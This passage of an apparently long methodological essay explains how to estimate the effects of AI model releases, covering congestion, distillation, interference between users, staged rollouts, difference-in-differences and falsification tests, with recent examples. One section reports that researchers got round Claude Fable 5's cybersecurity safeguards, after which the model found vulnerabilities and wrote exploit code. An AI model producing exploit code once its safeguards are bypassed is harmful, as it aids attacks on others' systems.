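A model's results can also depend on how many people are using it. On 19 July Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions because two days of heavy demand had brought it close to the limit of its computing capacity. Business Standard's *Moonshot AI pauses Kimi subscriptions amid surging demand, IPO push* reports that Moonshot reserved its available capacity for people who had already paid and said the shortage would not affect them.

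Many users nonetheless found K3 slower than the leading American models. Taboga gives its speed as 32.9 output tokens per second, compared with 73.4 for Claude Fable 5. K3 is a very large model, so its size, rather than congestion, may be the reason.

Congestion can change which model comes out ahead. Suppose people complete 80 percent of their tasks with H when its servers have room and 72 percent when they are overloaded, compared with 75 percent with L. A small trial before the launch would find H 5 points ahead. If the launch then overloads H's servers, H falls 3 points behind, or 4 points if the people who left L have freed up its servers and raised its rate to 76 percent. Each figure is correct for a certain number of users, so "the effect of H" has no single value until someone specifies that number.

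The pause also affected who ended up in each group. Someone who tried to subscribe on 20 July and couldn't would count as a non-user of K3, although she probably had more in common with its subscribers than with people who never wanted it.

### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can improve its model through distillation, which means sending many requests to a competitor's model and training on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. Taboga reports that Anthropic alleged more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges, and attributed roughly 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train K3, and no court or regulator has settled the claims.

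If the developer of model L trains it on model H's answers, L improves because H exists, and a long study will understate what H added. Retraining takes time, so a study of the first few weeks after H's release should be fairly safe from this bias.

Distillation could also affect benchmarks and deployed results differently. Taboga points out that small errors accumulate when one model imitates another. If the imitator has a probability $\varepsilon$ of departing from the original's path at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one departure in a task of $T$ steps is

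$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^T.$$

If $\varepsilon$, the chance of a mistake at each step, is 1 percent and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10 percent in a ten-step task and 63 percent in a hundred-step task. The imitator has learned only from situations that the original reached, so it may be unable to recover from those its own mistakes create.

A distilled model might score close to the original on short questions but not on long jobs. Including such models in a validation study would make the benchmark look less useful than it is for models trained in other ways. Taboga considers it an open question how well distillation works.

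### Several models on one job

The Business Times describes an entrepreneur in Los Angeles who runs the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on his own server for some of the work he used to do with Claude Code. He finds it as good as Claude for around 70 percent of his daily tasks. People can also split a single job between models, for instance by having an expensive model plan a software change and a cheap one write it.

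Suppose L completes 50 percent of hard jobs alone, but 65 percent when H does the planning. If the pull request names only L, L appears to have improved by 15 percentage points. Following the same programmers or adjusting for difficulty does not remove this error. The researcher can avoid it by defining access to H as the treatment and counting finished jobs, without crediting each job to one model.

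Mixing models is more common among some users than others. Fradkin found that each of four popular apps used several models. In the coding apps Cline and Roo Code, for instance, DeepSeek and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had substantial use alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Demirer and colleagues' Azure data, by contrast, most companies gave all or nearly all of their usage to one model, although the share using more than one in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025.

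The findings are compatible, because an app's total combines many users who may each favour one model. They suggest that joint use was rare in the typical company in 2025, although a substantial minority of the companies with several models gave a second one at least 15 percent of their usage. Azure offered mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so these figures do not measure how often companies combined models from different suppliers.

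### Shared projects and reviewers

People who work on the same project can affect each other's results even if each of them uses only one model. A programmer using L may find her work easier because a colleague used H to tidy up the code, or harder because H's users have filled the review queue.

Suppose 100 developers on a project each submit one pull request a week using model L. The maintainers can review 100 requests a week and merge 90 percent of those they review, so each developer gets an average of 0.9 requests merged. Then half the developers switch to model H and submit 1.5 requests each. The maintainers now receive 125 requests and review a random 80 percent of them. On average, H's users each get $1.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.08$ requests merged, and L's users each get $1 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$.

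The project still merges 90 requests a week, because the gain of 0.18 requests for each of H's users is offset by an equal loss for each of L's users. The difference-in-differences is $(1.08 - 0.9) - (0.72 - 0.9) = 0.36$ requests per developer, which could be mistaken for a large gain in the project's output.

### Partial interference

If anyone's choice of model could affect anyone else, each of $n$ people would have $2^n$ potential outcomes, one for each way of dividing H and L among them, and researchers could learn almost nothing from a study. *Toward Causal Inference with Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) makes the problem manageable by assuming partial interference, which means that people can affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. In its design, the researcher randomly assigns each group a share of people to treat, then randomly chooses who in the group gets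 the treatment.

Let $\bar Y(z, \alpha)$ be the average result of people with model $z$ in groups where a share $\alpha$ has H, and let $\bar Y(\alpha)$ be the average result of everyone in those groups. In the example, each project is a group and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

| Effect | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: having H rather than L when half the project has H | $\bar Y(H, \alpha) - \bar Y(L, \alpha)$ | +0.36 |
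| Indirect: what H's arrival does to people who keep L | $\bar Y(L, \alpha) - \bar Y(L, 0)$ | −0.18 |
| Total: what H's users gain compared with a project without H | $\bar Y(H, \alpha) - \bar Y(L, 0)$ | +0.18 |
| Overall: the change for the whole project | $\bar Y(\alpha) - \bar Y(0)$ | 0 |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The difference-in-differences correctly estimated the direct effect, which a developer deciding whether to switch from L to H in this project would want to know. A manager who wants more merged code should look at the overall effect and spend the money on reviewers.

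### Exposure mapping

Real collaborations often don't divide into separate groups. A developer may contribute to five open-source projects, each with different people. Aronow and Samii (2017), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects under General Interference*, use an exposure mapping for such cases. This is a rule that reduces everybody's assignments to the few facts that matter for one person:

$$E_i = f(z, \theta_i),$$

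where $z$ lists who has which model and $\theta_i$ describes person $i$'s connections. For instance, $E_i$ could record whether she has H herself and whether at least one of her collaborators has it. The method assumes that her result depends on $z$ only through $E_i$.

People differ in their chances of each exposure, so the researcher has to weight the results. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets H. A developer with one collaborator has a chance of $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$ of having L while her collaborator has H. With two collaborators, her chance of having L while at least one of them has H is $1/2 \times 3/4 = 3/8$. Well-connected developers are therefore over-represented among L's exposed users. Writing $\pi_i(e)$ for person $i$'s chance of exposure $e$, the estimated average result under that exposure is

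$$\hat\mu(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\mathbf{1}[E_i = e]\,Y_i}{\pi_i(e)}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[E_i = e]$ is 1 for people who had exposure $e$ and 0 for everyone else. Developers with no collaborators have no chance of this kind of exposure, so the estimate cannot cover them.

In an experiment, the coin tosses determine $\pi_i(e)$. After an ordinary release, people choose their own models, so the researcher has to estimate these chances, with all the difficulties of self-selection. She also needs to know who works with whom. The mapping can only handle interference that reaches some people and not others. If L's price falls for everybody, there is no unexposed group to compare them with.

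### Assigning firms, regions or weeks

A simpler remedy is to give the same model to all the people who might affect each other, for example by randomly assigning whole firms or regions to H or L. In the review example, a project where everyone has H would receive 150 requests and still merge 90, so comparing whole projects would show the correct overall effect of zero.

Assigning whole firms makes the estimate less precise, because people in the same firm tend to have similar results. With $m$ people per firm and a correlation $\rho$ between their results, the variance is $1 + (m - 1)\rho$ times what it would be if the researcher had assigned people individually and they did not affect each other. For 20 firms of 100 people and a correlation of 0.05, the variance is 5.95 times as large, so the 2,000 people provide about as much information as 336 independent ones.

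A single firm can instead give everyone H in some weeks and L in others, in random order. This compares people with themselves and keeps colleagues on the same model. But the weeks affect one another, because code written with H on Friday is still there on Monday, and people who know the schedule may save their hard tasks for H. Leaving out the first days of each period or making the periods longer reduces the carry-over, but both leave less data.

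| Design | Interference it can contain | What it cannot fix when competition is global |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning whole firms | Shared code, shared reviewers and borrowed accounts inside a firm | Price cuts for all customers, rival releases, servers shared with other firms, open-source projects with outside contributors |
| Assigning whole regions | Effects between firms in one region, and congestion if each region has its own servers | Worldwide prices and rival releases, distillation, projects and users that cross borders |
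| Alternating over time | Colleagues' effects on one another within a period | Price cuts, retrained rivals and other changes that last through both H's and L's weeks |

Regional boundaries are easy to cross. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but The Business Times describes a video creator in Chengdu who used it through a virtual private network and an intermediary. When Anthropic blocked his account, he moved to OpenAI's Codex.

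### The effect on one user and the effect on the market

All three designs take place after H's release, so even the people assigned to L live in a market that contains H. Let $Y_i(z, 1)$ be person $i$'s result with model $z$ in that market, and $Y_i(z, 0)$ her result in a market where nobody ever released H. The effect on one user of having H rather than L is

$$E[Y_i(H, 1) - Y_i(L, 1)].$$

The effect of the release on the whole market is

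$$E[Y_i(Z_i^1, 1) - Y_i(Z_i^0, 0)],$$

where $Z_i^1$ is the model that person $i$ chooses when H exists and $Z_i^0$ the one she would have chosen otherwise.

Suppose everyone completes 70 percent of their tasks with L before H is released. Ten percent of users then move to H and complete 80 percent. L's developer responds by cutting its price, which raises the completion rate of the remaining 90 percent of users to 72 percent and would have done the same for those who moved if they had stayed. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 8 points, which is how much the users who moved would lose by going back to L now. The release raises the average completion rate across all users by $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$ points, of which 1.8 come from gains among people who never used H.

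An employer choosing between the two models needs the 8. So does a researcher validating a benchmark, provided she wants to include L's new price in the comparison. A government deciding whether to allow a release would want the 2.8, which is much harder to estimate because there is no second world market without H to compare with. A before-after comparison of all users would give 2.8 only if nothing else had changed their results in the meantime.

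## Which release events come closest to random assignment?

In an experiment, the researcher decides at random who gets H and who gets L. In a release, someone else decides, such as an engineer short of servers, a regulator, a sales department or the users themselves. The less that decision depends on anything that affects results, the closer the release comes to an experiment. The table lists designs roughly from most to least random.

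| Design | Comparison | Assumption that replaces randomisation | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison of models | People who drew H and people who drew L | None about who gets which model | People drop out, or reach the other model elsewhere |
| Staged rollout | People with H and people still waiting for it | Without H, both groups would have changed equally | The company serves its keenest customers first |
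| Waiting list or eligibility cutoff | People just inside and just outside the line | People near the line differ only in access | People move themselves across the line, or crossing it brings other benefits |
| Regional restriction | A restricted region and similar regions | Without the restriction, the regions would have changed equally | Something else happens in the restricted region, or people get round the rule |
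| Outage | The same people during the outage and at similar times | The timing has nothing to do with the work going on | Heavy use causes the outage, or people postpone their work |
| Withdrawal or retirement | People who lose H and people who were not using it | Without the withdrawal, both groups would have changed equally | The company withdraws H because of how it performs, or because a replacement is ready |
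| Open-weight launch | People who run the model and people who don't | Among people with similar records, running it is unrelated to their results | Skill and hardware affect both adoption and results |

The cause of a particular event matters more than its place in the table. A court order restricting a model in one region over a trademark may be a better natural experiment than a staged rollout in which salespeople pick the first customers.

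### Offers, cutoffs and outages

A lottery often decides only who may use H, not who does. Suppose a company invites a random half of its users to try H, and the invited half complete 2 percentage points more of their tasks. Half of the invited people use H, and so do a tenth of the others, who reach it through another product. The invitation therefore changed the model for 40 percent of people, and the effect on those people is

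$$\frac{E[Y \mid \text{invited}] - E[Y \mid \text{not invited}]}{\Pr(H \mid \text{invited}) - \Pr(H \mid \text{not invited})} = \frac{2}{0.5 - 0.1} = 5 \text{ points}.$$

This calculation assumes that the invitation affects results only by getting people to use H, and that it discourages nobody from using H. An invitation that included tips on writing better prompts would break the first assumption. Dividing by 0.4 makes the standard error 2.5 times as large.

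If a company fills places from a waiting list in order of arrival, the first people in are probably the most eager, so a better comparison is between those who joined just before the places ran out and those who joined just after. An eligibility cutoff allows a similar comparison. If H is open to customers who spent at least \$1,000 last month, a researcher can compare those who spent \$1,010 with those who spent \$990. But if customers knew the rule, some will have bought extra credit to qualify, and there may be an unusually large number just above \$1,000. Even if nobody did this, the comparison estimates the effect only for customers who spend about \$1,000.

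Having more people in the data doesn't help much with a regional restriction. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT covered thousands of developers, but a public holiday or strike in Italy would have affected most of them at once, so Italy counts as a single observation when estimating the ban's effect.

Users do not choose to have an outage, and the same person can be observed with and without the model. However, servers often fail when demand is high, which is also when people are busiest. Many users also wait for the model to come back. A programmer who normally finishes 8 tasks a day might finish 5 on the day of an outage and 11 the day after. Looking only at the first day would credit H with 3 tasks that the outage merely delayed. The most useful outages for comparing H with L are those in which software automatically sends H's requests to L, because people then keep working with a model they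 did not choose.

### A staged rollout with two groups

Suppose a company gives H to one group of customers in February and to a second group in March. Between January and February, the first group's completion rate rises from 70 to 78 percent. The group still waiting goes from 68 to 71. The difference-in-differences is

$$(78 - 70) - (71 - 68) = 5 \text{ points}.$$

Comparing the two groups in February alone would give 7 points, but 2 of those existed in January.

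The credibility of the estimate of 5 depends on why the first group got access first. One of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 called phased rollouts "underutilized". This person argued that companies often can't give a new product to everybody at once, so academics who coordinated with them could get experimental variation cheaply. The researchers add that when operational constraints such as server capacity, geographic order or user tiers determine the timing, it may be unrelated to users' ability or motivation. Tiers are a doubtful example, since people choose their tier and pay for it.

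This is one person's opinion, and only one of the 16 practitioners interviewed worked at an AI company, so we can't infer from the interviews how often companies pass up such chances. The interviews do suggest that the field has little experience with the design, since 15 of the 16 studies discussed were randomised trials. The median number of participants across all 16 studies was 110.

Tribbia, writing from inside Google, is more pessimistic about experiments at launch. He says that when marketing, press coverage and seasonal demand all change at once, it can become intractable to determine whether the model caused a rise in engagement, even with conventional experimental methods. That seems too strong if the company randomizes the order of the rollout, because users who have the model and users still waiting for it then see the same advertisements and news. His claim fits better when everyone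 gets the model on the same day, which is the case his within-version estimator addresses.

The commercial obstacle is probably harder to overcome. A company that holds back its better model, H, risks losing waiting customers to a rival, and those who wanted H most will tend to leave. Rollouts are therefore often short, and GPT-6 Astra's was due to take only days. A few days is enough to compare how people rate individual answers, but not to see whether H helps a team finish a three-month project.

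### Groups that start at different times

Longer rollouts have their own statistical problem. The second group also gets H in March. Suppose nothing else changes between February and March, and H adds 5 points in a group's first month and 9 in its second, once people have learned to use it.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, with H from February | 70% | 78% | 82% |
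| Second group, with H from March | 68% | 71% | 76% |

For many years, economists usually analysed such data with a two-way fixed effects regression,

$$Y_{gt} = \alpha_g + \lambda_t + \beta D_{gt} + e_{gt},$$

where $D_{gt}$ is 1 if group $g$ has H in month $t$, $\alpha_g$ absorbs lasting differences between groups and $\lambda_t$ absorbs changes common to both. With groups of equal size, the estimate of $\beta$ here is 3. That is lower than the effect of H on either group in any month.

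The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon explained in 2021 where such results come from. The regression takes a weighted average of all the two-group comparisons in the data, including those that use an already treated group as the control. From January to February, the first group gains 8 and the waiting group gains 3, a difference of 5, which is the correct effect. From February to March, the second group gains 5 and the first group, now the control, gains 4, a difference of 1. The first group gained those 4 points because it was getting better at using H, so subtracting them removes part of the effect being measured. The average of 5 and 1 is 3.

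Write $\tau_g(t)$ for the effect of H on group $g$ in month $t$. If the groups would otherwise have changed equally, the second comparison gives

$$\tau_2(\text{March}) - \big[\tau_1(\text{March}) - \tau_1(\text{February})\big] = 5 - (9 - 5) = 1.$$

If the effect had stayed at 5 points, the bracket would be zero and the regression estimate would be correct. If the first group's effect had grown to more than 15 points, the estimate would be negative even though H helped everybody. The effects of AI models may well grow as users gain practice.

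Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna proposed a remedy, also in 2021. They estimate a separate effect for each group and month, using as controls only people who don't yet have the treatment. If $G$ is the month in which someone gets H, the effect in month $t$ on the group that started in month $g$ is

$$ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid G = g] - E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid G > t].$$

The researcher then decides how to average these effects. In the example, this method estimates an effect of 5 points for the first group in February. It gives no estimate for March, because no group is still waiting by then. Suppose a third group had stayed on L until April, with completion rates of 66, 69 and 69 percent in January, February and March. The first group's effect in March would then be $(82 - 70) - (69 - 66) = 9$ points, and the second group's would be $(76 - 71) - (69 - 69) = 5$ points.

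To measure a six-month effect this way, the company has to keep some people on L for six months. New models have arrived so quickly in 2026 that H might be out of date before the last group gets it.

### Experiments that assign people to different models

Researchers can also randomly assign access to models themselves instead of relying on a company's staggered release. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic and randomly assigned each to one of 13 language models or to no AI. Each translator translated one text unaided and then five more of about ten minutes each. Three experienced translators graded the work on a seven-point scale, and an average grade of 6 or more earned a \$2 bonus.

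Merali (2025) describes a second experiment, under the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. He again used 13 models and a control group without AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and ranged from revising a report to making a chart in a spreadsheet. The payment was \$15, or \$30 for a grade of 5 or more out of 7.

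Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

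All three studies relate results to the computing power that developers used to train each model.

| Work | Outcome | Change with ten times the training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Time taken | −12.3% |
| Translation | Grade | +0.25 points out of 7 |
| Consulting, analysis and management | Time taken | About −6%, not statistically significant |
| Analysis and writing tasks only | Grade of the model's own answer | +0.51 points out of 7 |
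| Analysis and writing tasks only | Grade of a person using the model | No detectable change |
| Political persuasion | Shift in opinion, all models | +1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13) |
| Political persuasion | Shift in opinion, models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85) |

Training compute, a rough measure of capability, predicted better results in translation. None of these slopes is the $\theta$ of the validation equation, because none uses a public benchmark score. A researcher could use the same data but replace compute with each model's score on a fixed test.

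Merali's second experiment comes closest to a benchmark, because expert graders also marked the answers the models gave on their own. The strongest models averaged more than 6 out of 7, compared with 3.52 for people working without AI. Yet people who used a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. They improved the drafts of weak models and made those of the strongest models worse. The models' own scores on the same tasks therefore did not predict the quality of the work people did with them.

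The size of the bonus can't easily explain this, because handing in the best model's answer unchanged would usually have earned it. Participants may have written poorer prompts than the test used, or trusted their own judgement too much. The models also had little or no access to tools, so the result might not hold for today's coding agents. Newer models did save time, with each later year of release associated with about 8 percent less time per task ($p \approx 0.04$).

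Random assignment makes the comparison between any two models fair, but it doesn't randomise the models' characteristics. Larger models also tend to be newer, and they come from different developers with different training methods. Hackenburg and colleagues partly separated size from training by giving open models of different sizes the same additional training for conversation. Among these models, ten times the compute added 1.83 points of persuasion (interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable relation between compute and persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.50 points, more than twice the gain predicted from ten times the compute. The researchers think these versions are the same size and differ only in their post-training, so a study that recorded only the name "GPT-4o"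 would have missed the difference.

The number of models also limits what these experiments can show about capability. Merali's translation regression has 1,392 observations, but the variation in compute comes from only 13 models.

The outcomes also don't fully reflect deployed use. The translators rated the tasks' similarity to their usual work at 3.53 out of 5, and the British adults were taking a paid survey. The models tested also become outdated quickly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) argues that research on persuasion often can't address the risk from frontier models, partly because many studies cover a single model family or an earlier generation.

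### Bounding the effect of an untested model

Repeating a trial for every new model is expensive. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recalled reviewers asking for another model, and pointed out that a study with people is not "a static benchmark that you can just re-run". Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, work out what an earlier trial implies about a model it did not include.

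The paper's main example is software that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The trial randomly assigns hospitals to use the software or not. For each patient, the model's output $A$ is either an alert or no alert. Its performance $M$ is a benchmark score, such as its accuracy on a test dataset. The patient's outcome, $Y(A = a, M = m)$, depends on both, because staff who know that a model is reliable may respond differently to its alerts.

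Chen and Oberst then make three assumptions. The first is that the same output from a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome:

$$Y(a, m) \le Y(a, m') \quad \text{if } m < m'.$$

They also assume that when the software gives no alert, staff act as they would without it, and that outcomes lie between a known minimum and maximum.

Suppose the model in the trial raised an alert for risk scores above 50, and a new, more accurate version does so only above 60. Ninety percent of patients score 60 or less. They would get no alert from the new version, and 94 percent of similar patients survived in the hospitals without software, so the forecast for them is 94 percent. The other 10 percent of patients did get alerts in the trial, and 70 percent of them survived. With a better model, their survival should be at least 70 percent, and it can't exceed 100. The new version's overall survival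 rate therefore lies between

$$0.9 \times 94 + 0.1 \times 70 = 91.6 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.9 \times 94 + 0.1 \times 100 = 94.6 \text{ percent}.$$

The method is much less informative if the new version raises alerts that nobody saw in the trial. Suppose it lowers the threshold from 50 to 40, and 8 percent of patients score between 40 and 50. No patients like them got an alert in the trial, so their survival rate with one could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. This alone makes the range for overall survival 8 points wide. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend including several models in the original trial.

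Researchers can also check the assumptions by including several models. Among patients for whom two models gave the same output, average outcomes should be no worse in the hospitals with the better model. If neither model gave an alert, average outcomes should be equal across the hospitals.

Staff trust in a model could undermine both assumptions. If a highly accurate model raises a false alarm, staff may follow it when they would have questioned a worse model, so that patient is worse off under the model with the better score. When a trusted model raises no alarm, staff may skip a check they would otherwise have made. The tests compare averages, so they would miss harm to some patients if others gained as much.

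The method suits models that choose from a short list, such as software that sorts support tickets. It needs cases in which the old and new outputs agree, and two chatbots almost never give the same answer to a long question. A researcher could treat two pieces of code as the same output if both pass the same tests, but would then have to assume that their other differences don't matter to users.

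### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government's order to suspend Claude Fable 5 was largely unrelated to ordinary users' results. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way round some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The outcomes of programmers' pull requests that week, for example, presumably played no part. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026 and had to disable the model abruptly, so users had no time to bring work forward.

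The cause was still partly related to the model's abilities, however. With its safeguards bypassed, Fable 5 found software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could do the same. For a study of ordinary programming, this mainly limits how far the results apply, since governments are more likely to suspend leading models than average ones. The problem would be more serious for a study of security work, because the ability that led to the order would also affect the outcome.

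The model's return is weaker evidence than its removal, because the return date depended partly on Anthropic's work on the new safety classifier. The price also changed soon afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), subscribers' plans included the model only through 7 July. After that, they needed usage credits, as MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026) also reports. From 8 July, the subscribers still using Fable 5 were those who thought it worth paying for separately, which may be one reason its share of pull requests in Hua's treated group recovered only to 27 percent.

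The suspension also changed benchmark ranks without changing any score. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 held the top accessible score on AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-week tasks, "by default" while Fable 5 was offline. In principle, this could show whether buyers respond to first place itself, but Fable 5's users needed a replacement anyway, so GLM-5.2 might have gained users even if nobody had looked at the ranking.

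### GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and OpenAI models in Cursor

OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT but kept it in the API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models. This retirement looks less like random assignment. Developers usually retire a model when they have a newer one they consider better, which ties both the decision and its date to performance.

Because GPT-5.5 stayed in the API, a study could use difference-in-differences to compare ChatGPT users, who lost the model, with API customers, who didn't. But these groups do very different work, and a ChatGPT user who was determined to keep GPT-5.5 could have moved to the API. It might be better to compare ChatGPT users who were still using GPT-5.5 at the end, and so had to switch, with those who had already moved to its successor. A forced switch includes people who would never have chosen to move, which removes one kind of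 self-selection. But the estimate would apply only to people who stayed with the old model until the end, and they may be the ones with the least to gain from the new one.

OpenAI's plan to end access to its models in Cursor, an AI code editor, resulted from a change of ownership, which is easier to separate from model performance. OpenAI announced the decision on 28 August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cutoff. The natural comparison is between Cursor users who relied on OpenAI's models and those who relied on Claude.

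The long notice weakens this comparison. Users had eleven weeks to try other models or leave Cursor, so a researcher should define the groups by what people used before 28 August and keep following those who left. SpaceX also has its own Grok models and might promote them in the editor at the same time. The Claude users were not a stable control group, because Claude Fable 5.2 launched on 9 November, according to MacRumors, three days before the proposed cutoff.

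## How can the assumptions be tested with few releases?

Researchers can check part of each assumption behind a release study against data, but they can only argue for the rest. For example, a researcher studying the removal of OpenAI's models from Cursor could check whether users of those models and users of Claude had similar trends before the 28 August cutoff. She couldn't check whether the trends would have stayed similar after the cutoff if OpenAI had kept its models there, because nobody can observe that.

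| Assumption | What researchers can check | What they have to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Users and tasks look alike on everything recorded | They are also alike in unrecorded skill and difficulty |
| Parallel trends | The groups changed equally before the release | They would have kept doing so without it |
| Overlap | Each recorded kind of task went to both models | The same holds for differences nobody recorded |
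| One version | The endpoint's answers stayed the same between audits | Any change the audits missed did not affect results |
| No interference | Results with other models did not jump at the release | The release had no slower or more general effects on them |

König and colleagues point out that nobody can test independence with observational data alone. Testing it requires an experiment or knowledge of how people came to use each model.

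### What failure would look like

The usual check for a difference-in-differences is whether the groups changed equally before the release. Suppose H's future users had already been gaining 2 points a month on everyone else. That drift would probably continue, and it would be counted as part of H's effect. Roth counted more than 70 recent papers in the journals of the American Economic Association that looked for such trends in a plot. A long record is better, according to the World Bank blog Development Impact, because a difference in trends has more time to emerge. But frequent releases make such records rare in AI.

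A placebo-date test would fail if the same analysis found a jump as large as the real one on, say, half of the pre-release dates tried. An effect that appears before a policy starts suggests confounding, according to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026). Before a model release, though, such an effect may also mean that people were saving up work for the new model.

Researchers can also repeat the main analysis on an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected, a test described in *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016). The true effect on such an outcome, for example one measured before the treatment, is zero. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde ran this test on non-experimental data about job training and found many large negative "effects". According to *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), these were a sign that the groups were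 not comparable.

Epidemiologists call this kind of outcome a negative control. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study in which older people vaccinated against flu were hospitalized less often than those who weren't. The association was nearly the same before the flu season, when there was little flu to prevent, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

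In a study of a support team, phone calls could be the negative control if staff handle them without AI. Suppose staff who adopted H improve more than their colleagues, by 5 points on written tickets and 4 points on calls. Most of the gain on tickets then probably comes from something other than H, such as a training course.

*Negative controls and how to use them* explains that the control must be subject to the same confounding as the main outcome, and that researchers should state the expected direction of the bias in advance. The staff's commuting time would be a poor control because it would show no effect whether or not they had taken a course. H must also have no influence on the control. If H saves staff an hour a day and they spend it preparing for calls, part of the 4 points is an effect of H. *Negative controls* adds that two opposing biases can cancel and produce a falsely reassuring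 zero.

Tribbia's simulation included an outcome of this kind, the number of prompts, which he generated with no effect. His method correctly found none ($p = 0.288$), which is evidence that it does not find effects where none exist. This test would reveal a separate trend among engineers only if the trend also changed how many prompts they sent.

A balance check compares the users and tasks of the two groups before the release. Suppose 40 percent of the tasks of H's future users are hard, compared with 30 percent of everyone else's, and the completion rate is 40 percentage points lower for hard tasks. The difference in task mix would then make the completion rate of H's users $0.1 \times 40 = 4$ points lower than everyone else's. This calculation is more useful than a significance test, which will detect even a trivial imbalance among a million users but may miss a serious one among 50.

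For the version assumption, failure would be an endpoint whose answers to a fixed set of prompts change in, say, the fifth week.

If the no-interference assumption fails, results may change for a model that the release should not have affected. Suppose people who never used H start completing 3 percentage points more of their tasks with L in the week H comes out. The cause could be the end of the school holidays, which would have helped H's users too, or a price cut that L's developer made in response to H. Checking a third model with no price cut can help the researcher tell which, because its results should also rise if the holidays are the cause.

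### Why passing a weak test proves little

Suppose two groups were diverging by 3 points before a release, and a researcher estimates that divergence with a standard error of 3 points. A test at the usual 5 percent level will detect it only 17 percent of the time. She would pass the check 83 percent of the time with this bias and 95 percent of the time without it, so passing is almost no evidence that the bias is absent. *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (2022) makes the same point about small placebo samples. It also warns that finding some bias does not necessarily overturn a result. For example, a bias of half a point can't explain an estimate of 5 points.

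*A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) recommends an equivalence test instead. The researcher chooses the largest bias she could tolerate, say 1 point, and the check passes only if the 90 percent interval rules out anything larger. An estimate of zero with a standard error of 3 now fails, because its interval runs from −4.9 to +4.9. With a standard error of 0.5, the interval is −0.8 to +0.8 and the check passes.

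Keeping only the studies that pass can make matters worse, a problem that Kwon and Roth (2024), in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*, call pre-testing. Suppose H's future users gain 2 points a month on the others regardless of H, and let $e_t$ be the random error in the measured gap in month $t$. H comes out after month 0. The measured divergence before the release and the difference-in-differences are then

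$$2 + e_0 - e_{-1} \quad \text{and} \quad \tau + 2 + e_1 - e_0.$$

The study is more likely to pass when $e_0$ happens to be low, because the first expression is then closer to zero. A low $e_0$ also raises the second expression, so among studies that pass, the estimate is too high by more than 2 points on average.

### Bounds based on earlier divergence

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the question of whether trends were parallel with how far apart they could have moved. Let $\delta_t$ be the divergence between the groups by period $t$ that H did not cause, measured from the last period before the release, so that $\delta_0 = 0$. Their relative-magnitudes restriction is

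$$|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \le \bar M \cdot \max_{s<0} |\delta_{s+1} - \delta_s| \quad \text{for } t \ge 0.$$

In words, the groups diverge in any one period after the release by at most $\bar M$ times their largest one-period divergence before it. Setting $\bar M = 0$ gives exact parallel trends.

Suppose the largest divergence before the release was 2 points and the estimate for the first month after it is 5. If the divergence in each later month is at most $\bar M$ times as large as the earlier one, then, ignoring sampling error, the true effect in the first month lies between $5 - 2\bar M$ and $5 + 2\bar M$. It must be positive if $\bar M$ is below $5/2 = 2.5$. If the estimate for the second month is also 5, that month's effect is guaranteed to be positive only if $\bar M$ is below 1.25, because two months of divergence can add up to $4\bar M$.

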